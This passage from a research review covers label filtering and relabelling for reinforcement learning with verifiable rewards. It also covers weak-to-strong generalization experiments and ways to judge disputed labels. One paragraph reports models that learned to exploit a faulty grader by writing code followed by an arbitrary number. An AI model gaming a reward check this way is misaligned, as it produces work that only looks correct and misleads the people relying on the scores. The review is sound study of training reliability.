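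Zhang and colleagues detected no gain from stricter tests, but those tests covered only 143 of 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes that had passed. Most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons rest on single runs. Still, lenient tests are another fault that an all-fail filter can't find.

Checking tests with models can be fairly cheap. Zhang and colleagues spent at least $1.30 per task, not counting some of the GPT runs. A single rating from Claude, made without running any tests, agreed with their final verdict on 91% of tasks, and one from GPT agreed on 95%. They have not tested whether this simpler check is good enough for training.

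### What hard problems can teach

A problem that a model fails on every recorded attempt may be one it solves rarely. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) warns against treating problems with no success in eight attempts as truly unsolved, since a model with only a 5% success rate on a problem will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256 attempts.

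In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took about 1,250 maths problems that the model gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times out of eight and had it try them again, with no training in between. The model solved 9.5% of them at least once. The limit on response length also caused some failures. On a set of harder problems, raising the limit from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) reduced the share of never-solved problems from 33% to 11%.

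Lu and colleagues also tested whether a little help would make such problems solvable. They chose 98 problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved, although its attempts finished within the limit. For each, they wrote a simpler problem that used some of the same reasoning steps and put it in the prompt with a worked solution. They checked that the example did not reveal the solution to the original. With this help, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its average success rate rose from 0% to 46.9%.

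This result came from prompting, not training, so it shows only that the model was close to being able to solve the problems. The labels were also unusually trustworthy, because Lu and colleagues kept only problems where at least one of five stronger models had reached the labelled answer. They therefore still used an all-fail filter, but with stronger models, and their results don't cover the problems it removed.

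They then used hard problems as patterns for new ones. Their method breaks a hard problem into simpler parts, writes new versions of the parts, recombines them and keeps the results that gpt-oss-120b solves sometimes but not always. They compared the resulting training data with the collection of about 78,000 problems from which the hard ones came. Average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks was 61.2% before training and rose to

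- 62.3% after training on the full collection
- 67.0% after training only on problems from it that the model sometimes solved
- 69.8% after training on the new problems.

Ordinary filtering clearly helped. But the model already solved about 82% of the collection on every attempt and failed every attempt on only 6%, so the filter mostly removed problems that were too easy. Part of the gain came from fitting answers into the 16,000-token limit. When Lu and colleagues doubled the limit at test time, the model trained on the filtered problems scored 3.9 points below the untrained model, while the one trained on the new problems scored 1.5 points above it. After training on the new problems, the model also solved 25% of the 1,250 original hard problems at least once, up from 9.5%.

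Models can learn from rare successes if there are enough of them. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles in which a familiar rule stops working. When the right action was rare, a run learned it either everywhere or not at all. They could predict which would happen from the expected number of groups in which the action succeeded at least once. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning the action, although this threshold shifted with model size and training settings.

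Suppose 1,000 problems all require the same unfamiliar idea, and a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts. If it attempts each problem eight times in one pass over the data, about 77 groups of attempts will contain a success, well above 35. A filter that first tries each problem eight times and drops those with no success would keep only about 77 problems, and one pass over those would produce about six groups with a success. The model might then never learn the idea unless it made many passes over the remaining problems.

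Training only on hard problems also has a drawback. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) sorted problems from a maths dataset by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them, then trained the model on different parts of the sorted set. They measured *coverage*, the share of test problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
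|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Only training on hard problems widened coverage, and only on two of the three benchmarks. The gains were small, given that 0.2 points on MATH-500 is one problem out of 500. More clearly, training on easy or mixed problems narrowed coverage, while training on hard ones mostly did not. "Hard" here means rarely solved, because Nguyen and colleagues first removed the problems that the model still could not solve after training.

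When they trained on the hard problems for four times as long, overall coverage fell. The model solved more and more of the problems it couldn't solve before training, but it forgot how to solve easier ones. Forgetting may depend on model size. Liu and colleagues stopped training on a task once all eight attempts at it succeeded. Between steps 350 and 500, the success rate on these tasks fell from about 95% to 85% for a model with 4 billion parameters, but hardly changed for one with 9 billion. A team that keeps more hard problems may also need to keep some easy ones, at least for a small model.

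### What wrong labels cost

A team that keeps never-solved items will also keep some wrong labels. Earlier experiments suggested that this hardly matters, because models trained with RLVR on only incorrect answers did nearly as well as models trained on correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of the answers labelled incorrect in one of these experiments and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset listed only one, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro and further checks to remove 16.4% of the supposedly incorrect answers.

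They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on different mixtures of correct and incorrect labels. Compared with training on clean labels, accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the labels were wrong and 8.5 to 10 points lower when all of them were. Training on entirely wrong labels worked no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the required format. With half the labels wrong, methods intended to make training more robust, including DAPO, did about as badly as ordinary GRPO.

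These wrong labels were particularly harmful because they were the model's own mistakes, answers it already tended to give. The model therefore received 149% more reward from the wrong labels than from the correct ones, and training made the mistakes more frequent. An all-fail filter would remove few of these labels, because the model often matches them.

Mistakes by human annotators did similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 items from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. Training on the uncorrected items lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models, compared with training on the corrected ones. An error rate of 62% is very high, so errors in most datasets should reduce accuracy less.

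In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared *active* wrong labels, which the model sometimes gives as answers, with *inactive* ones, which it never gives. They planted errors of each kind in 800 maths problems and trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 24.8% on six maths benchmarks before training.

| Share of labels wrong | Accuracy with inactive errors | Accuracy with active errors |
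|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% active errors, the model ended up worse than before training. With 90% inactive errors, it still improved a lot, although only 80 correctly labelled problems were left. The scores do not fall smoothly, so the small differences in the middle rows may be due to chance. Wrong labels on never-solved items are inactive, at least when training starts. Under ordinary GRPO, keeping them should therefore do less harm than Zhu and Kang's figures suggest.

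Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain mathematically why some studies find that RLVR tolerates errors. They assume the grader makes random mistakes on individual attempts. As long as the grader is more likely to accept a correct attempt than an incorrect one, training reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect grader, only more slowly. If it is more likely to accept an incorrect attempt, training makes the model worse.

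Wrong labels cause systematic grading errors, not random ones. On each mislabelled problem, the grader rejects every correct answer and accepts any answer that repeats the label's mistake, so the model learns the wrong thing. If 10% of labels are wrong, the grader may still accept about 90% of correct answers overall, which makes the errors look harmless.

The kind of mistake also matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with graders that made consistent errors. When one grader rejected correct answers written in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect grader. Another grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the models began writing code followed by an arbitrary number. Their accuracy fell almost to zero. This suggests that rejecting correct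 answers is less harmful than accepting wrong ones. But the faulty tests in SWE-Gym have hidden requirements that differ from task to task, so a model can't satisfy them all by changing one habit.

### Replacing labels with the model's own answer

A pipeline could also correct labels while the model trains. In Yang and colleagues' method, *Online Label Refinement*, the model attempts each problem several times in every pass through the data, and the program records the most common answer and its share of the attempts. After the first few passes, this answer replaces the label if its share has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over the passes so far. This is in effect a contrary-majority filter that relabels items, with the model in training as its panel.

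The method worked well on planted errors. With half the labels wrong, average accuracy rose from 36.1% to 44.9% for inactive errors and from 35.5% to 41.9% for active ones. In the run with active errors, over 90% of the answers that met both conditions were correct. The method can work because the correct labels on other problems improve the model's general ability, so the model starts to find the right answers to mislabelled problems too.

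That requires the model to be heading toward the right answer. Yang and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label, and they exclude problems whose correct answer the model cannot produce. They also planted their errors without regard to whether a problem tends to lead to a particular mistake. On a problem that does, the majority answer can be wrong while the label is right.

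*MENTOR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from failed attempts, includes a problem that four attempts all get wrong. It asks whether there is a set of real numbers that is nowhere dense but not F-sigma. A nowhere dense set leaves a gap inside every interval, however small, and an F-sigma set is a union of a sequence of closed sets. The correct answer is yes, but all four attempts answer "No", each with a different flawed argument.

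Online Label Refinement would keep this label if every attempt answered "No" from the start, because the share of that answer couldn't rise. But if half of the early attempts broke off without an answer, the share answering "No" might rise from 50% to 90% over five passes as the model learned from other problems to finish its attempts. Both conditions would then hold, so "No" would replace the correct label, and training would start to reward a wrong answer that had earned nothing before.

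A mathematician could have settled whether every nowhere dense set is F-sigma without counting votes. The Cantor set is nowhere dense, so all of its subsets are too. It has more subsets than there are F-sigma sets, so some of its subsets are nowhere dense but not F-sigma.

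## Experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor

Online Label Refinement relies on a model learning to give correct answers where its training labels are wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI started a line of experiments on how far a model can do this with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they trained a strong model on labels from a weak one. The experiments are also relevant to filtering because they show what a strong model does with labels it disagrees with.

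### The design and its measure

Each experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on half of a dataset with its true labels. This model is the *supervisor*, and its answers on the other half are the *weak labels*.
2. Train a strong model, the *student*, on the weak labels.
3. Train another copy of the strong model on true labels, to see how well it could have done. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*.

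The result is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) gives a typical example. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the supervisor GPT-2 scored 64.7%. The student, Qwen-14B, scored 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on true ones. The student therefore recovered 13.2 of the 28.7 points between the supervisor's score and its own score with true labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 46%. A PGR of zero means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a negative PGR means it did worse.

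Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles and the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On the language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their supervisor's performance and that of the same student trained on correct labels. On chess, students recovered almost none of this gap with the weakest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. On the preference data, they usually recovered about 10%.

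### A loss that discounts disagreement

A student trained in this way can also learn its supervisor's mistakes. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(*f*, *w*) + α × CE(*f*, *h*)

Here *f* is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", *w* is the supervisor's probability, and *h* is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE stands for cross-entropy, which grows as the prediction *f* moves away from its target. The first term pulls the student toward the weak label, and the second toward its own answer. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student learns the task before its own answers have much influence.

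The two terms are equivalent to a single term with the target (1 − α)*w* + α*h*. For example, suppose α = 0.75 and the student and supervisor disagree, with the supervisor giving "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the student giving it 0.2.

- **The weak label is wrong.** A SciQ item asks whether "acid snow" is what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. The student correctly leans toward "no". Its target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training leaves its answer almost unchanged. With ordinary training, the target would be 0.9, and the student would learn the mistake.
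- **The weak label is right.** The item asks whether to drive the 50 metres to the car wash. The supervisor says "yes", and the student, misled by the short distance, leans toward "no". The target is again 0.225, so the student keeps its wrong answer.

The calculation is the same in both cases because the loss does not include the true answer. Once α reaches 0.5, even a supervisor that is certain of "yes" cannot raise the target above one half if the student's rounded answer is "no". The student's answer can then change only through what it learns from other items. Burns and colleagues call this a confidence loss, but it works this way even when the student is not confident. A student that gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 will usually get the same target of 0.225, which pushes it further from the label.

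With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets, such as those where larger models do worse than smaller ones even when trained on true labels.

Burns and colleagues measured students' agreement with right and wrong weak labels separately. The loss reduced agreement mainly with the wrong ones, which is encouraging. But students would get most of the correctly labelled items right anyway, so their average agreement with right labels can hide a large drop on the few items they would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a supervisor labels 700 of 1,000 items correctly, and a student using its own judgement would get 650 of those and 250 of the other 300 right. If the student ignores the labels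 completely, it scores 90%, agrees with 93% of the right labels and repeats only 17% of the wrong ones, but it learns nothing from the 50 right labels that could have corrected it.

Later tests of the loss gave weaker results. With GPT-2 as supervisor on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Lang, Huang and Li's student model scored 62.2% with the loss and 65.9% without it. GPT-2 scored 64.9%, so the PGR with the loss was negative (−11%). *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found a slight improvement from the loss with a smaller α of 0.2.

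*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tested whether a strong student could learn a style of answering that it lacked from a weaker teacher. The experimenters could not change the loss function of the commercial models they used, so they trained the student on two answers to each question, one from the teacher and one of its own. Accuracy improved, but the student picked up less of the style, because training on its own answers reinforced what it already knew and weakened what it learned from the teacher.

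### When supervisor and student know different things

Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained every pair on 15 of the language tasks using the confidence loss. Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors were less alike before training, as measured by CAPA. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since a supervisor that is much more accurate than the untrained student can teach it more and also tends to give different answers. With the accuracy gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35.

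They then sorted the test items into four groups by whether the supervisor was right and whether a student trained on true labels was right. The group sizes follow from the average accuracies they report.

| Supervisor | Student trained on true labels | Share of test items | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76.3% | Not given as a figure |
| Wrong | Right | 10.0% | 71.9% |
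| Right | Wrong | 2.9% | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.8% | Not given as a figure |

Of the results in these experiments, the third row comes closest to measuring what happens to a correct label that the student would dispute. The student trained on weak labels got 42.2% of these items right, and Goel and colleagues conclude that it learned those answers from its supervisor. Some of those successes may be luck, because a student that is nearly undecided on an item can get it right by chance. Even so, the student missed more than half of the items on which its supervisor could have corrected it. Goel and colleagues also observe that the student reverts to its earlier tendencies more often on new items than on its training items.

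An experimenter who looks only at overall accuracy has little reason to care about this loss. Suppose a new method raised accuracy in the second row from 71.9% to 90% and cut accuracy in the third row to zero. The student would gain 1.8 points and lose 1.2, a net gain of 0.6, so the method would look like an improvement even though it had removed everything the student learned only from its supervisor.

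### Why a student can beat its supervisor

Theories of the gain differ mainly in what they assume about where the weak labels are wrong. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tie it to *misfit*, the amount by which the trained student still disagrees with the weak labels. For tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference, they prove that

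student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. In the proof, the functions the student can learn form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Training picks the function in the set closest to the supervisor's. If the truth is also in the set, a version of Pythagoras' theorem shows that this function is closer to the truth than the supervisor's is.

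The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth exactly, so anything in the weak labels that it cannot fit must be an error. Without this assumption, misfit can instead measure how much worse the student is than the supervisor. Suppose four items have true values of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the supervisor labels all of them correctly, and the student can only learn to give every item the same answer. It learns the average, 1, and the misfit is (1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3. The supervisor's error is 0, so all of the disagreement is the student's error, and most of it comes from the item with value 4. Charikar and colleagues allow for such students with an extra error term that grows with the distance between the truth and the best function the student can learn. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result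 to classification with cross-entropy.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student model corrects its weaker supervisor's wrong labels. It assumes that wrongly labelled items are similar to many correctly labelled ones, that the supervisor is wrong on fewer than half of the items it labels in each class, and that the student mostly gives similar items the same answer. To copy a wrong label, the student would then have to get many of the similar items wrong too.

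One of their examples is a rule that labels every review containing "incredible" as positive and every review containing "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can copy the rule along with its mistakes, such as labelling "an incredible waste of time" positive. One that represents meaning may place that phrase close to "a horrible waste of time", which the rule correctly labels negative, and so learn that both are negative. The assumption fails when the supervisor mislabels a whole group of similar items, as with the Shiba Inus labelled "fox". A student that treats similar items alike can also overrule a correct label when an item resembles others with a different answer.

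Burns and colleagues' experiments support the idea that the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. They made several sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but different errors, and the students' results varied widely. Students largely overcame random errors but did much worse with errors that were easy to reproduce. In an extreme test, the experimenters wrote the weak label into each question so the student could copy it. Average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

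Students also tend to learn the supervisor's errors late in training, as networks do with deliberately planted errors. On the language datasets, stopping at the step with the best accuracy on true labels gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found a similar sequence in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, a mathematical analysis of small image networks. When data was plentiful, the student corrected labels early in training, and further training could undo the benefit.

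A team with several supervisors also has to decide how much to trust each one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the supervisors' predictions and unlimited unlabelled data may not be enough to decide this. It describes two possible worlds in which two supervisors give exactly the same labels but the truth differs. Their labels contain a pattern that the student cannot represent. In one world, the first supervisor has this pattern right, and training on its labels raises the error from 3.25 to 4.25 because the student drops something true. In the other, the supervisor has it wrong, and the error falls from 11.25 to 8.25 because the student drops a mistake. This is the identifiability problem again, but a modest number of trusted labels can solve it for the linear students in the paper. Choosing the best weights for *m* supervisors requires estimating at most *m* − 1 unknown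 quantities from those labels.

### Filtering the weak labels

Burns and colleagues trained the student only on the 5% to 20% of weak labels in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%, even though the supervisor's confidence was a fairly reliable guide to whether its labels were right.

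*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activations, whether each weak label is correct. The network learns this on a different dataset with known labels, and the student then trains on the labels the network rates most likely to be correct. The paper compares this method with others, including an agreement filter that kept only questions on which two weak supervisors gave the same answer. Every method kept the same number of questions. The table shows the accuracy of students from the Qwen3 family on general-knowledge questions.

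| Training data | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 77.3% | 79.4% |
| Weak labels, random choice | 78.5% | 83.8% | 86.0% |
| Weak labels, two supervisors agree | 77.2% | 82.9% | 85.1% |
| Weak labels, highest predicted trust | 80.0% | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| True labels | 80.6% | 85.2% | 87.0% |

For these students, choosing questions by agreement worked worse than choosing them at random, but it helped students from another family, OLMo2. In most of the general-knowledge tests, the trust filter did almost as well as true labels, but randomly chosen weak labels already gave most of the improvement.

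On chess puzzles, the 14B student scored 44.1% with the trust filter, above the 39.9% it scored with the dataset's own labels. The filter favoured easier puzzles. To test whether this explained the gain, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose puzzles of the same difficulty without regard to trust. This helped the smaller students, but the 14B student scored 35.9%, below the 38.1% it scored with randomly chosen puzzles. The larger student evidently needed some of the harder puzzles that this selection left out. With an OLMo2 supervisor, a 13B student scored 41.5% with the filter, well below the 54.5% it scored with true labels.

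The chess experiment also revealed an apparent fault in the labels. About 5% of the moves that the filter kept differed from the dataset's answer. A chess engine often rated these moves at least as highly as the official answer, and two thirds of them led to a winning mate. Replacing them with the official answers made the students slightly worse. Chess engines evaluate moves independently of the labels and the model, so the experimenters could tell that a weak model had contradicted a label and been right.

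In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) used several supervisors to judge individual steps in a model's reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another. They sorted the steps by whether the supervisors agreed about that step and whether they tended to agree about similar steps. Training only on steps that met both conditions, about 62% of the labels, worked about as well as training on all of them. Adding steps that the supervisors disagreed about, but where they mostly agreed about similar steps, improved the results on a cell type that was not in the training data.

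Chan and colleagues expected the remaining disputed steps, those with disputed neighbours, to do harm, but these steps helped in some settings. The researchers suggest that a minority of these steps are hard rather than incorrect. They could not check this because they had no expert labels for the steps.

Lang, Huang and Li's method replaces or adjusts weak labels instead of discarding them. A classifier predicts whether the student knows the answer to a question. If the student probably knows it, the student's own answer replaces the weak label. Otherwise, the method adjusts the weak label toward the labels of similar questions. The method beat the confidence loss on all three datasets tested, and raised accuracy on BoolQ from 62.2% to 68.6% with GPT-2 as supervisor.

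The method depends on the classifier, which Lang, Huang and Li trained on school science questions. Given one question that the student could answer and one that it could not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% of the time on SciQ, but only 64% of the time on a set of commonsense puzzles and 48% on school maths problems, where a coin toss would score 50%. On the maths problems, it would therefore have replaced labels roughly at random, regardless of whether the student could answer the question. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses a related procedure that first discards questions the weak model answers inconsistently, then brings some of them back with answers from the partly trained student. This recovers hard questions but loses any correct weak labels on them.

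| Experiment | What happens to a doubtful weak label | Accuracy reported where the label is right and the student wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, confidence loss | Counts for less than the student's answer | No, but agreement with right and wrong labels shown separately |
| Goel and colleagues | Same loss | Yes, 42.2% on test items |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues | Discarded | No, overall accuracy in the main results |
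| Chan and colleagues | Left out of training | No, overall scores in the main results |
| Lang, Huang and Li | Replaced or adjusted | No, overall accuracy only |

### Training on easy items only

Losing the hard items would not matter if a model could learn everything it needs from easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, 2024) found that this is sometimes nearly true. Models trained on easy items often did as well on hard test items as models trained on hard ones, with hardness measured in seven ways, including school grade level. They add that easy data can be the better choice even for someone who cares only about hard questions, because hard data costs more and has more wrong labels.

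*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) offers a possible explanation for how a strong model can outperform its weaker supervisor. Some items contain both an easy pattern and a hard one that lead to the same answer. A weak model labels these items correctly using the easy pattern, and the strong model learns the hard pattern from them. The strong model can then answer items that contain only the hard pattern, without having trained on any. This requires both patterns to lead to the same answer. In the car-wash question they conflict, so ordinary questions about short distances would teach a model to answer "walk".

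Other results are less favourable. Burns and colleagues trained models on chess puzzles rated below various difficulty cutoffs, using true labels. Training on easy puzzles improved the average score, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. For the language datasets, they measured each item's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that could reliably answer it, and kept the number of training items the same. Including harder items generally raised accuracy, but small models got worse when the items were too hard for them. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reviews the conflicting findings, including a study where the hardest examples gave the largest gains and easy ones gave very little.

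These experiments use true labels throughout, so they cannot show what happens when a weak label is right and the student is wrong. They also treat hard items as one group. A long calculation and an exception to a familiar rule can both be hard, but practice on easier problems is much more likely to help with the calculation.

### Why these results may flatter filtering

The researchers had true labels in all of the weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their students against true labels many times while developing their methods, although they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets aside until the end. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' trust network and Lang, Huang and Li's classifier both learn from correctly labelled data on related tasks. A team with a disputed dataset may have no comparable labels, in which case it would not find out if its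 classifier had stopped working, as happened on the maths problems.

The experiments also use tasks that people can already do, and text about these tasks is common in training data. A strong model's first answer on such a task is usually right. Burns and colleagues note that this may make the model's knowledge unusually easy to bring out. They tested this concern with an image model that had never been trained on object labels. Its supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, scored 56.6%, and the student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the student having seen the answers before. But the student was still better than its supervisor at classifying these images, as it is by design in every experiment of this kind.

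That advantage determines whether siding with the model corrects more labels than it spoils. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, when either the supervisor or the student trained on true labels was right, but not both, it was the student 78% of the time. Suppose instead that experts have labelled 95% of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and that a model is right on 80%, with independent errors. The label is right and the model wrong on 19% of the questions, and the reverse holds on 4%. When they disagree, the model is right only 17% of the time, so a rule that sides with it would discard or overwrite almost five correct labels for every wrong one.

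## Judging a disputed label when no person knows the answer

When a model is more accurate than the experts who wrote the labels, a disagreement between them is more likely to mean that the label is wrong. Suppose experts have labelled 90% of a set of yes/no questions correctly and a model is right on 99%, with independent errors. The model is right and the label wrong on 9.9% of the questions, and the reverse holds on 0.9%, so the model is right in eleven out of twelve disagreements. The model could learn from the label in the twelfth, but the experts can't reliably identify which one that is, because they make ten times as many mistakes as the model does.

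### An expectation that turned out to be wrong

Experts and models can also share a false expectation. The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, ω, describes how quickly the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows with *n*. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about *n*^2.81 operations. By 2024, researchers had found methods with an exponent of about 2.371. ω can't be lower than 2, because the product has *n*² entries, and *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) notes that many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), computer scientists' opinions on the question came down to "a sense of how the world should be".

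In October 2026, OpenAI published a matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 9/4. Several mathematicians re-proved the result, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out an algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, so ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is 9/4.

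Suppose a dataset from early 2026 had asked for ω and labeled the answer 9/4. Models trained on the literature of the time and required to give one number might well have answered 2 every time. A contrary-majority filter would then have discarded a correct label, and a specialist reviewing the flag would probably have approved, having read the same papers. Nobody ran such a test, and a careful model would have replied that the question was open. Nobody could have justified the label at the time either, so keeping it would have required a way to mark it as unsettled.

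### Proofs and programs

A formal proof can settle a label even if nobody knew the answer beforehand. The author writes the statement and every step of the argument in a language such as Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the ones before it. OpenAI's proof is 111 pages long, but Maier describes the formal statement as short and readable. It defines which calculations qualify, counts each operation as one unit and states that the exponent is 9/4. Another program checks that the proof establishes exactly this statement, so a reader only has to understand the statement to know what has been proved.

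To apply this to a disputed label, a team could have models look for a proof of the label and a proof of the panel's answer. A checked proof of either would settle the dispute. If the models found neither, the team still wouldn't know which answer was right, and for ω in early 2026 the models would almost certainly have found neither.

A formal proof can also prove a slightly different statement from the one in the dataset. The formal version of the theorem about ω leaves out division, which the written version allows. This hardly matters here, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. Such differences can matter a great deal elsewhere, as they did with the valid but inaccurate formulas in FOLIO and MALLS. Even so, a formal proof is much safer than an unchecked one. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts,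 none of which had a formal version, because of a sign error.

Running a program is the equivalent check for code, but it covers only the inputs that someone tries. Someone may also still have to judge the result, for example by deciding whether an alternative fix in the SWE-Gym audit was correct. For some labels, an example can confirm only one of the possible answers. A single fast enough algorithm would prove that ω is at most 9/4, but failed attempts to find one, however many, would not prove that none exists.

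### Checking a model's answers against each other

When nobody can check an answer directly, people may still be able to check whether several answers are consistent with each other. For example, Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage of a World Cup must be at least as high as its chance of winning the tournament. If a model's forecasts break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the rule alone isn't enough to tell which. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used rules like this to test chess engines, forecasts and legal judgements.

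A beginner can prove that a superhuman chess engine has misjudged a position, without knowing the right evaluation, by checking whether the engine's evaluations are consistent. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win, so the evaluation should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues tested 200,000 such positions on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any person. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of them and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of three to seven.

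GPT-4's forecasts were much less consistent. For 11% of events, its probabilities that the event would and would not happen added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Asking it to consider both questions together cut this to 3%, but serious disagreements between reworded versions of the same question rose from 13% to 17%. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones are probably more consistent, but the result suggests that training a model to pass one consistency check may not make it more consistent in general.

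A team could test a disputed label by asking the panel related questions. Models that recommend walking to the car wash would presumably also answer that the car has to be there, and that it stays at home if its owner walks. Those two answers would be evidence for the label "drive" and against the models' vote.

Checking for contradictions doesn't work if the models' mistake is consistent with everything else they say. Someone who believed that ω was 2 could have answered every related question without contradiction, because no known result ruled it out. Fluri and colleagues warn that a model may pass every check and still be wrong.

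### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most people asked whether it is Philadelphia say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and historic city. People who know the right answer tend to expect that others will get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) use this expectation in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask people for both an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will vote, then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

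To see why this can work, imagine that 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% say "yes" when it isn't. People know these two rates but not whether Philadelphia is the capital. They start out thinking both cases are equally likely, and treat their own inclination as evidence.

1. Someone inclined to say "yes" puts the chance that Philadelphia is the capital at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say "yes".
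2. Someone inclined to say "no" puts the chance at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 20%, and predicts 66%.
3. Since 60% of people say "yes", the average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%.
4. "Yes" gets 60% of the votes, fewer than predicted. "No" gets 40% when people predicted 27%, so the rule chooses "no".

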